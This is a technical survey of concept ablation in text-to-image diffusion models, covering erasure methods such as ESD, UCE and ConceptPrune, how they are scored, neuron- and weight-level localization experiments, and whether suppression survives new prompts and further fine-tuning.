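# Reliability and durability of concept ablation in generative image models

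## How image generators work and what ablating a concept means

Concept ablation means altering a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept. A concept is an object, style, person or attribute that a prompt can name and a viewer can recognise in the picture. Much of the literature calls this concept erasure or unlearning. *VisualErase* (2026) states the usual aim, which is to remove the target while preserving everything else the model can draw.

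Developers train image generators on captioned pictures from the web, too many to vet, and the finished model can imitate living artists, draw recognisable people and produce explicit images. Retraining on cleaner data takes a lot of computing and only partly works. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model whose makers had filtered its training set, took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector still found explicit content in 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes little computing, but anyone who has the model's files can switch the filter off. These limits explain the interest in changing the weights of an existing model.

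### From noise to image

Most ablation methods started on Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and expands latents back into pictures. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or fragment of a word). This encoder usually comes from CLIP, a network that gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The third part, a denoising network called a U-Net, shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then enlarges it again.

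To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise, and adjust the weights until the network can predict that noise from the noisy latent, the caption and the time step (a number for how noisy the latent is). Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the program subtracts part of the prediction, and these two steps repeat, often about fifty times, until a clean latent remains for the autoencoder to expand into an image. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. Changing the seed changes the composition even when the prompt stays the same, so claims about suppression have to be tested on many seeds, because an edited model that omits a cat with one seed may draw it with another.

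The prompt alone steers this process rather weakly, so programs add classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program subtracts the empty-prompt prediction from the other, multiplies the difference by a guidance scale greater than 1 (7.5 in the image-quality tests of Gandikota and colleagues), and adds the result back to the empty-prompt prediction. This pushes the image further towards what the prompt describes.

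### Where the prompt enters the picture

Text reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent produces a query vector $q$. Each text vector $c$ is multiplied by two weight matrices to give a key, $k = W_k c$, and a value, $v = W_v c$. The layer compares every query with every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one (softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the values for each position. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe this as the step that assigns visual meaning to words. Roughly, the keys govern where in the picture a word takes effect and the values govern what it contributes. Both matrices act directly on the text vectors, so editing methods often target them.

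Other layers depend on the words only indirectly. Self-attention layers exchange information between positions in the picture, and feed-forward layers transform each position separately through a wide middle layer of neurons. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which describes the ESD method, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Self-attention contributed to the car in both pictures, but cross-attention contributed only when the word was in the prompt. When the researchers retrained only the cross-attention layers to remove Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they retrained the remaining layers, traits of his style also disappeared from pictures in other painters' styles.

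The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so a concept is not confined to one word's vector. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy.

Newer generators change most of this design. Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX use flow matching. The network learns to predict the velocity $\varepsilon - x$ along a straight line from a picture $x$ to a noise sample $\varepsilon$, whereas the older models predict the noise. A transformer replaces the U-Net. Text and image tokens sit in one sequence and attend to each other, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks (*ReFlex*, 2025), which keep separate weights for text and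 image tokens, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which both use the same weights (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025, *FLUX.1 Kontext*). Existing ablation methods need adapting to this design. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied existing retraining methods directly to Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model with only single-stream blocks, and the model produced noise. They attribute this to the shared weights, which process both the prompt and the picture, so that suppressing a word damages the image. Confining the update to text tokens restored usable images. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that most evaluations of retraining methods used U-Nets. A percentage measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore weak evidence about how a method will perform on FLUX.

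### Three operations under one name

"Ablation" can mean three things. First, a researcher can set the activity of a neuron, a learned feature or a column of attention scores to zero while the model generates, leaving the stored weights unchanged. Jiang and colleagues tried this on Z-Image and found that zeroing the attention column for a word removed the object, but slight spelling changes in the prompt brought it back. Second, a researcher can prune the model by permanently setting the weights most closely tied to the concept to zero. Third, a researcher can retrain or rewrite weights so that the concept's prompt produces something else. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept ablation" for this kind of retraining, which need not turn any units off.

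If switching off a few units removes a concept across many seeds, that is evidence that those units help produce it. Retraining, by contrast, can remove a concept from the output without revealing where the network represented it or whether it is still there.

Ablation methods also differ in how easily someone can undo them. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the generator's internal activity using a few features from a large learned set, is added to the generator as a separate module. Kumar and colleagues object that anyone with the files can remove it and recover the original behaviour. Their own method, BLOCK, falls between the categories. It permanently replaces the layer that carries text into the generator with a sparse imitation of that layer, then disables the features that respond to the concept.

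### Six ways to edit the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from March 2023, needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It fine-tunes the model towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is a partly denoised latent at time step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt that names the concept. $\epsilon$ is a noise prediction, made with the prompt when $c$ appears in the brackets and without it otherwise. The original weights, $\theta^*$, stay frozen. The arrow means that training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to move the left side towards the right side. The term in square brackets is the guidance direction, which points towards the concept. The minus sign reverses this direction, and $\eta$ scales it. After 1,000 small updates, prompting with the concept's name steers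 the image away from the concept.

Gandikota and colleagues tested object removal on ten classes from ImageNet, a standard labelled image collection, using 500 images per class and an off-the-shelf classifier to detect the objects. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the nine other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely between classes. After the removal of "church", the classifier still found churches in 54.2% of images, and the researchers note that the edit tended to remove crosses but leave the building. A larger $\eta$ suppresses the target concept more but also does more damage to other concepts. In tests on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and cut it by 34%.

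*Ablating Concepts* appeared in the same month. Unlike ESD, the method from Kumari and colleagues requires an anchor, a broader concept that replaces the target, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh. For an object, they generated 1,000 anchor images from 200 prompts and then inserted the target's name into each prompt. In their model-based variant, the network learns to make the same prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as for "a cute little cat". The noise-based variant uses ordinary training on mismatched pairs, such as a Grumpy Cat caption with a picture of another cat. The model-based variant learned faster and did less harm to neighbouring concepts. Ablating one concept takes about five minutes.

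Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from August 2023, involves no iterative training. It solves directly for new key and value matrices:

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\big\|_2^2\;+\;\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|_2^2$$

$W$ is the new matrix and $W^{\text{old}}$ the original. $E$ is the set of concepts to erase; $c_i$ is the text vector of one of them, and $c_i^{*}$ is the vector of its replacement, for example "art" for a named artist. $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve, with text vectors $c_j$. The double bars with the small 2s mean the squared length of a vector. Minimising the first sum gives an erased name the keys and values of its replacement, and minimising the second keeps the keys and values of the preserved names as they were. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so an exact ("closed-form") formula gives the minimum in less than a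 minute. The formula includes a matrix inversion, which can fail when the lists of concepts are short. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes UCE with a third term that ensures the matrix can be inverted and also helps preservation.

MACE (2024) handles up to 100 concepts at once, while Lu and colleagues found that existing methods typically managed fewer than five. It first applies a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, that rewrites the keys and values of the words around the target so that they no longer carry traces of it. Training then produces a small add-on for each concept that reduces attention to the target's own tokens in the part of the picture where the object appears. This training focuses on the later stages of generation because the early stages lay out a generic face or scene, and changing them would also affect everyone who shares a first name with the person being removed. A final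 closed-form step merges the add-ons into one set of weights.

MACE's add-ons are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), a form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of images. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a learned correction $BD$, the product of two thin matrices, to give $W + BD$. $B$ has $r$ columns and $D$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than either dimension of $W$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Training a LoRA therefore takes little computation, and the result is small enough to share as a separate file. Researchers use LoRAs to remove concepts, in MACE and elsewhere, and users of open models train them to add new characters or styles.

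SalUn and EraseDiff come from machine unlearning, a field that grew out of requests to delete personal data from trained models. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first computes how strongly each weight affects the training loss on the target concept. It then retrains only the more influential half of the weights, so that the model responds to the concept's prompt with its prediction for some other prompt. The choice of weights seems to matter, since retraining a random selection in a small model of ten object classes turned some pictures into noise and damaged unrelated classes. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) introduces EraseDiff, which redirects the prompt in much the same way but changes how training balances erasure and preservation. Simply adding the losses for these two goals pulls the weights in conflicting directions, so EraseDiff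 instead improves performance on retained data under the constraint that the erasure loss must also fall.

### How researchers score an edit

The detection rate is the share of generated images in which a classifier or a human rater finds the target concept, so lower is better. Kim and Qi call this quantity the "erasure success rate", which is easy to misread because a perfect erasure scores zero. SalUn's "unlearning accuracy" is 100% minus the detection rate.

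The classifier used to check the images is the weak point in these measurements. In the ESD experiments it recognised only 15.6% of the cassette players that the unedited model generated, so the fall to 0.6% after the edit is less impressive than it looks. Laboratories also get different rates for the same method. In the ESD paper, the classifier still recognised an average of 12.6% of the images after editing, which is equivalent to an unlearning accuracy of 87.4%. Fan and colleagues reported 99.4% for ESD using the same ten classes, form of prompt and type of classifier. For "church", the two unlearning accuracies are 45.8% and 98.6%. Training or sampling settings presumably account for the gap, which is much larger than the 0.4 points by which SalUn beat ESD on average in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

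CLIP score measures how similar an image and a text are in CLIP's vector space. Researchers compare images with the target's name to measure removal, and with ordinary captions to measure whether the edited model still follows prompts. The score is a coarse measure, since real photographs in the ESD paper score lower against their captions (0.1561) than Stable Diffusion's pictures do (0.1592). The scale also differs between papers. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores 31.32 in the UCE paper, which uses prompts from the same COCO caption collection.

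FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images, typically generated pictures and real photographs, using statistics of the features that a recognition network extracts from them. A lower score means the sets are more alike. Because FID compares whole sets, it may not reflect changes to a particular concept, and it can even improve after an edit. One ESD model scored 13.68, against 14.50 for the original. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reference photographs contained no nudity, the concept they had erased. FID and CLIP score can also conflict. Of ten training recipes that Esser and colleagues tabulate on one dataset, the one with the best CLIP score had the worst FID.

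The UCE experiments show how much both measures can miss. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists. They also used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to compare the images that the original and edited models made from the same prompt and seed.

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower means less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
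| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |

Ablating up to 100 artists barely changes the CLIP score and FID, but the images drift steadily away from the originals, so stable scores don't mean the images have stayed the same. The model breaks down somewhere between 100 and 500 artists.

Accuracy on retained concepts is the share of images in which a classifier finds a concept that the edited model should still draw. The result depends on which concepts the researchers check. Removing "French horn" with ESD cut average accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%, although none of the nine is a musical instrument. Damage is easier to predict for retained concepts that resemble the erased one, and *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that covers five methods, found that the edited models have difficulty drawing them.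 According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks emphasise the strength of erasure and hardly examine these similar concepts, so a high published accuracy may mean only that the researchers checked concepts unlike the erased one.

### Reliability and durability

Lu and colleagues set three conditions for a good edit. Efficacy means that the target phrase no longer produces the concept, generality means that its synonyms don't either, and specificity means that unrelated concepts are unaffected. Reliability extends generality to how well suppression holds across wordings, scenes and random seeds not used in the edit. Researchers can measure it by generating more images from the edited model without changing its weights. According to *EMMA*, evaluations often cover few concepts and use simple, direct prompts, the conditions under which an edit is most likely to look complete.

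Durability is how well suppression holds after someone trains the weights further. Testing the edited model on more prompts cannot measure it, because that training changes the weights. The objectives of the six methods have no term for durability; they specify only the model's predictions or attention at the end of the edit. Kim and Qi tabulate 26 methods and describe only one, IMMA, in terms of resistance to fine-tuning.

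A claim that ablation is permanent may not mean that it survives further training. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD removes concepts "permanently", even from users who have the weights, but their tests of styles, objects and explicit content all used images from the edited model without further training. Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK persistent in the sense that no one can simply detach it from the model. Neither usage covers the ordinary case in which a user downloads an edited model and trains a LoRA on it for an unrelated style. The old concept may then return, an effect known as resurgence.

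Researchers therefore need to test separately whether an edited model still avoids the concept when the wording, scene or seed is new, and whether it still does so after further training, including training on unrelated pictures.

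## Experiments that locate and switch off neurons and weights

Switching units off is the kind of ablation that could show where a model represents a concept. Researchers first tried it on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into a picture in a single pass. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared the activity map of every unit in a middle layer with the output of a segmentation program, which labels each pixel as tree, window, door and so on. Units whose activity overlapped with the trees became candidates for representing them. Setting roughly twenty of these units to zero removed trees from pictures of churches, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible building or sky.

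The procedure removed people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms but only thinned out the tables and chairs. In the same study, switching off twenty units that produced visual defects improved image quality, while switching off twenty random units as a control made almost no difference.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied a related technique, causal tracing, to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They ran the model once with the intact prompt and once with noise added to the prompt's vectors, so that the concept vanished. Then they repeated the noisy run but copied in one layer's activity from the intact run. If the concept returned, that layer carried information about it. In the U-Net, many layers each restored part of the concept, and the pattern differed between objects, styles and actions. In the text encoder,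 nearly all of the effect came from the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name. This concentration may be specific to early versions of Stable Diffusion. When Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) traced newer models such as Stable Diffusion XL, they found no single dominant site.

In *Cones* (2023), Liu, Feng and colleagues looked for much smaller units. Starting from a few photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, they used gradients to find a small group of "concept neurons" among the key and value weights of the cross-attention layers. Switching this group off made the model draw the subject, the opposite of what happened with the tree units in *GAN Dissection*. By combining the groups for several subjects, they made the model draw those subjects together in one image, and with a little fine-tuning they managed four at once.

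### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) moved the search to the feed-forward layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.5 has sixteen. Each contains two matrices, one before and one after a wide middle layer of neurons. ConceptPrune deletes entries of the second matrix, $W$, which combines the neurons' activity into the layer's outputs. The paper calls each entry a "weight neuron", but here a neuron is a hidden unit with its own activity, and a weight is one entry of $W$, connecting one neuron to one output.

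The score for the weight that connects neuron $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert_2$$

where $h_j$ lists the activity of neuron $j$ over all prompts and positions, and the double bars mean the length of that list as a vector. A weight scores highly if it is large and its neuron is active. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for compressing language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. ConceptPrune looks among the highest.

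The method scores each weight twice at each denoising step with the same seed, once using prompts that name the concept ("a parachute in a park") and once using reference prompts that leave it out ("a park"). It marks a weight for deletion if the score with the concept is higher than the score without the concept and is among the top $k$ per cent in its row, which contains all the weights that feed the same output.

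Take an invented row of three weights, with a cut-off that admits the top two.

| Weight | Size | Neuron's activity with "parachute" | Activity without | Score with | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Weights A and B rank in the top two, but the method then drops A because it scores higher when the prompt has no parachute. Weight C belongs to the neuron that reacts most strongly to the parachute, but C is too small to rank in the top two. The method sets only B to zero.

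The size of a weight is the same in both scores, so the second condition depends entirely on whether the neuron is more active when the prompt names the concept. The ranking then picks out the connections through which such neurons contribute most to each output. The causal evidence comes from images that the pruned model generates, since the search itself doesn't test whether a weight changes the picture.

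Chavhan and colleagues combined the weights marked in roughly the first ten of fifty denoising steps and set them to zero throughout generation. They used $k=2$ for objects and styles, and chose $k$ by plotting erasure against retention, both measured by CLIP score. They chose the number of steps by looking at edited images, and found that including later steps visibly degraded them. The deleted weights make up less than 3% of the second feed-forward matrices and about 0.12% of the model.

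### What pruning removed, and what other laboratories found

To test object removal, Chavhan and colleagues used the same ten ImageNet classes as the ESD experiments, with 500 images per class. After pruning, a classifier recognised the target class in 1.7% of images on average and the nine other classes in 85.9%. They quote 2.7% and 80.2% for UCE. Parachutes (7%) and churches (6%) were the hardest to remove. Pruning to remove "English springer", a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related breeds.

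The style tests covered five artists, with 50 prompts each. In 94% of cases, the pruned model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's, by CLIP score. This measure is lenient because even a small drop counts. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9, and FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts for inappropriate content, the number of prompts that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47.

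Other laboratories have since run ConceptPrune and reported much worse results for retained concepts. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) repeated the ten-class test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*. On average across the classes, the classifier still recognised the target in 13.3% of images, and recognition of the other classes fell from 78.2% before the edit to 66.0%. Gas pumps, which had disappeared in the original experiments, remained in 36.8% of images. The original paper does not state in what share of the early steps a weight must be marked before the method deletes it. Nguyen and colleagues set this share to one half, and a different value in the original experiments might explain part of the gap.

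In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) pruned a model to remove five classes at once. Recognition of the targets fell to 2.7%, but recognition of the five classes meant to be retained was only 52.4%, including 22.5% for gas pumps. This test by other researchers mostly reproduced the original suppression but not the preservation. The original retention figure of 85.9% was already doubtful because it exceeds the 78.2% that both Nguyen and colleagues and the ESD researchers measured for the unedited model. Deleting weights is unlikely to make a model better at drawing nine unrelated objects, so different sampling settings are a more plausible explanation.

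### Weights that promote a concept and weights that inhibit it

ConceptPrune's score uses the absolute size of a weight, so it cannot tell whether the weight helps to produce the concept or holds it back. Component attribution, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, can. Let $J(w)$ be a number that measures how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses a concept. If $\tilde w$ is the same model with a small set $S$ of weights at zero, then

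$$J(w)-J(\tilde w)\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivative $\partial J/\partial w_i$ is the rate at which $J$ changes as weight $i$ grows. Multiplying it by $w_i$ gives the weight's attribution, an estimate of how much $J$ would fall if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 has an attribution of 0.1, so deleting it should lower $J$ by 0.1. A weight of 0.4 with a derivative of −0.3 has an attribution of −0.12, so deleting it should raise $J$ by 0.12. Nguyen and colleagues call these two kinds of weight positive and negative components. One forward and one backward pass compute the attributions of all weights at once, whereas deleting weights one by one and generating images each time would take far too long.

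To remove a concept, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the model's noise predictions for the concept's name and for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference, so removing it stops the name from steering the image. The estimate assumes that the effects of single weights add up, which holds only for small changes. To check the estimate, they deleted small random sets of weights 1,000 times and found that the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones.

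Deleting the 0.1% of weights that most promote a class cut recognition of that class from 78.2% to 1.8%, averaged over the ten classes. Recognition of the other classes fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a concept sits in a small number of weights, though they concede that some of those weights must serve several concepts. The hypothesis also requires that removing one concept leave the others unaffected, which a seven-point loss doesn't quite satisfy. Results also varied between models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier still found churches in 38% of images. Detections of explicit content fell by 95% on version 1.4, 64% on version 2.1, 87% on Stable Diffusion XL and 69% on version 3.5, which is a transformer.

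Deleting inhibiting weights had the opposite effect. For this experiment the researchers computed $J$ from five photographs of each class, using the model's ordinary training loss.

| Class | Recognised before | Recognised after deleting inhibiting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% |

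The other classes lost between 0.4 and 4 points. The five photographs were ones the classifier already recognised, and the same classifier scored the results, which is a weakness of the design. Some of the gain may therefore come from images that this classifier recognises more easily, rather than from the model generating the objects more often.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried strengthening the inhibiting weights. Multiplying them by 1.5 had no effect on recognition of the target class. Doubling them cut it to 3.5%, with other classes at 70.6%, almost the same result as deleting the promoting weights. Tripling them also damaged the rest of the model, reducing recognition of the other classes to 35.8%.

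### Pruning and patching several concepts in 2026

*Forget-It-All* extends ConceptPrune to several concepts at once. Deng and colleagues add a third factor to the score, which measures how closely the activity of a weight's neuron follows the output that the weight feeds. A weight therefore scores lower if its neuron is active but doesn't follow that output. They also require a weight's average score with the concept to exceed its average without it by more than one standard deviation, which screens out weights whose scores fluctuate regardless of the concept. The method combines how strongly and how often a weight responds over the denoising steps, and selects only weights that rank near the top in both their row and their layer.

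Deleting every weight marked for any of ten classes reduced recognition of those classes to 1.6% but damaged the images. Deng and colleagues found that a few weights had been marked for most of the classes, and they spared the 1,348 (of 207,571) that were marked for at least six. This raised the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 28.32 to 29.46 (the unedited model scored 31.42), while recognition of the ten classes rose only to 1.9%. Less than 1% of the marked weights therefore accounted for over a third of the drop in CLIP score. In the test with five erased and five retained classes, *Forget-It-All* left recognition at 2.1% for the erased classes and 76.7% for the retained ones, compared with 2.7% and 52.4% for ConceptPrune.

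*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes the activity of the feed-forward layers during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It first runs the model with a target prompt and an unrelated prompt and marks the places where the target produces the stronger response. During later generation, it replaces the activity at those places with stored averages. As an experiment, this has an advantage over setting the activity to zero. The following layers may almost never receive a zero there, so an object could vanish because the zero disrupts them. Averages from ordinary runs are less likely to cause such disruption.

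On four object classes (church, tench, French horn and garbage truck), ActErase left the target in 1.6% of images on average and scored 82.4% for other classes. Sun and colleagues' run of ConceptPrune on the same classes gave 3.7% and 68.5%. Removing churches again caused problems, raising FID from 17.0 for the unedited model to 24.8. The researchers also report success on Stable Diffusion 3, but their unedited copy had an FID of 71.4, which suggests it was not working properly. Anyone with the files can leave out the replacement step, as with other changes to activity.

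*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called NeurErase. It finds neurons related to the concept in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them during the early denoising steps.

### Whole blocks in transformer models

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in whole transformer blocks of PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). They scored each block by how much the concept's tokens add to the image tokens through attention, averaged over prompts and seeds. To test the highest-scoring blocks, they gave them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks received "the Batman walking through a desert". If Batman disappears from the image, the chosen blocks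 were passing on the information that made him recognisable.

How widely a concept was spread across blocks depended on both the model and the concept. High-scoring blocks clustered in a narrow part of SANA and were more scattered in PixArt-α. In FLUX, neutralising two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while animals still appeared after much larger interventions. In PixArt-α, neutralising four blocks suppressed the styles of about 80% of the artists tested, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. The evidence for this pattern is weak because it relies on a language model's description of the groups of artists.

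They then used the retraining method of Kumari and colleagues on only five blocks of PixArt-α to remove the styles of 30 artists. This worked about as well as retraining the whole model, did less harm to neighbouring styles, and used about 30% less memory.

### From "removing this removes the concept" to "the concept is stored here"

All these experiments support the conclusion that, under the tested conditions, the model needs the removed units to draw the concept. Removal alone doesn't show that the concept is stored in those units, because a unit can be necessary without storing anything specific. For example, cutting a radio's cable stops the music even though the cable doesn't store it.

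Making a concept disappear does not by itself show where the model stores it. In their doubling experiment, Nguyen and colleagues made objects disappear by strengthening inhibiting weights, with every promoting weight still in place. Deleting promoting weights also removes objects, so using disappearance to locate a concept would give two different answers. Breaking the model can suppress a concept too. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the activity in the feed-forward layers instead of only the marked places, detections of nudity fell from 14.1% to zero, but FID rose from 17.0 to 84.6. Suppression is therefore evidence about location only when other concepts survive.

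Where a concept is apparently located also depends on the operation used to remove it. Four studies compared layers, and all found the feed-forward ones to be better targets. Chavhan and colleagues reduced recognition of "tench" to 0% by pruning the second feed-forward matrices, but only to 21.2% by pruning cross-attention values. Over ten classes, Deng and colleagues reached 1.9% in the feed-forward matrices and 73.4% in the values. Yet UCE and ESD remove concepts by rewriting or retraining cross-attention, and NeurErase does so by deactivating neurons there. A plausible explanation is that cross-attention conveys the instruction to draw a tench and the feed-forward layers help to carry it out. Deleting a few cross-attention weights may leave the instruction mostly intact, while rewriting the whole matrix can redirect it.

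Different scoring rules also give different results. When Deng and colleagues pruned self-attention layers, recognition of the target class stayed at about 80%. Nguyen and colleagues chose self-attention weights by gradient and reduced it to 5.3%, although recognition of other classes fell to 58.0%. If a map places a concept outside self-attention, the scoring rule may only have missed the relevant self-attention weights.

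Work on language models had already raised this problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit, and that edits elsewhere could change the fact just as well. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result and suggest that tracing and editing may answer different questions. This has little practical consequence for concept ablation, because an edit can work even if the theory behind its location is wrong. It matters more for durability, because if a method has removed a necessary connection and left the rest of the concept in place, later training may need only to rebuild that connection.

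#### Units that serve several concepts

The counts in *Forget-It-All* give the most direct measure of how many weights concepts share. Deng and colleagues marked 207,571 weights for at least one of ten classes, and 42,562 of these, about a fifth, for two or more. The ten classes have little in common, and similar objects would probably share more weights. Consistent with this, removing "English springer" led to the loss of related breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also found that removing Rembrandt's style changed Caravaggio's, which resembles it, whereas removing Andy Warhol's had much less effect on other artists.

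A concept may also be stored as a pattern across many neurons rather than in any single one. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a small test on the word "cat" that treated each neuron in the cross-attention key and value matrices as a direction in space. Applying the same small rotation to every direction in a layer changed what the model drew for "cat". Rotating each neuron independently, which also changed the angles between them, degraded the whole image. If this single test on one word generalises, deleting individual weights disrupts a concept without removing a self-contained record of it.

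#### Backup pathways

Switching off units one at a time can also miss ones that matter. If two parts of a network can each produce a concept, switching off either one has little effect. Zarei and colleagues found that some artists' styles survived when the highest-scoring blocks received only the neutral prompt, so other blocks were supplying enough information to reproduce them. The tables and chairs in *GAN Dissection* may be a similar case. Researchers can look for links between units by switching off one and watching which others change, as *OrthoEraser* (2026) does with features from a sparse autoencoder.

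A backup may stay hidden until the conditions change. Nguyen and colleagues searched for prompts that defeat an edit and still got images of churches from both kinds of pruned model, so the remaining weights could produce them.

#### Dependence on the locating prompts

The neurons a search finds depend on the prompts it compares. To find neurons for objects in ConceptPrune, Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts such as "a parachute in a park" and "a park". Only the first includes a foreground object, so the comparison would also select neurons that respond to any foreground object. \
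Using "a kite in a park" as the reference would have excluded them. The style prompts are better matched ("a cat in the style of Van Gogh" against "a cat"), as are Zarei and colleagues' pairs, which replace Batman with "a character". *Forget-It-All* uses almost the same object prompts as ConceptPrune, but it spares the weights marked for most classes, which probably corrects part of the problem.

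Deng and colleagues varied the number of images used in the search. Recognition after pruning was 2.7% with one image per concept and 1.9% with ten, and using twenty gave no further improvement. They conclude that the method is stable under changes in grammar, context and phrasing. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because every prompt followed the same template and only the number of samples changed. It did not test whether a search based on "a parachute in a park" also finds the weights the model uses when a prompt describes a paraglider's canopy without the word "parachute".

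The settings also depend on the target. Deng and colleagues removed 0.7% of the weights in each layer for most classes but 3% for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps, because these were harder to erase. Such tuning is reasonable for an editing tool, but it weakens claims about where a concept is stored, because researchers who keep removing more weights until the object disappears will usually find a set that works.

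#### Which studies ran random controls

The simplest check is to switch off the same number of units at random and see whether the concept still appears. *GAN Dissection* did this for its defect units. The later studies' main results use other comparisons.

| Study | Comparison with the chosen units | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | Weights more active for the reference prompt | Whether style and object separate, in example images only |
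| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,000 small random sets of weights | Whether the attribution predicts changes in $J$ |
| Deng and colleagues | Other layers and other selection rules | Which variant erases best |
| Sun and colleagues | All feed-forward activity | Whether selection protects image quality |
| Zarei and colleagues | Every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α | Whether a faster search comes close to the best run |

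Of these experiments, the comparison by Chavhan and colleagues is the most informative about where a concept is located. Deleting the weights that responded more to "a cat" than to "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" distorted the cat and kept the style, while deleting the marked weights did the reverse. These opposite effects are hard to explain as general damage. However, the evidence is limited to selected pictures, with no detection rate.

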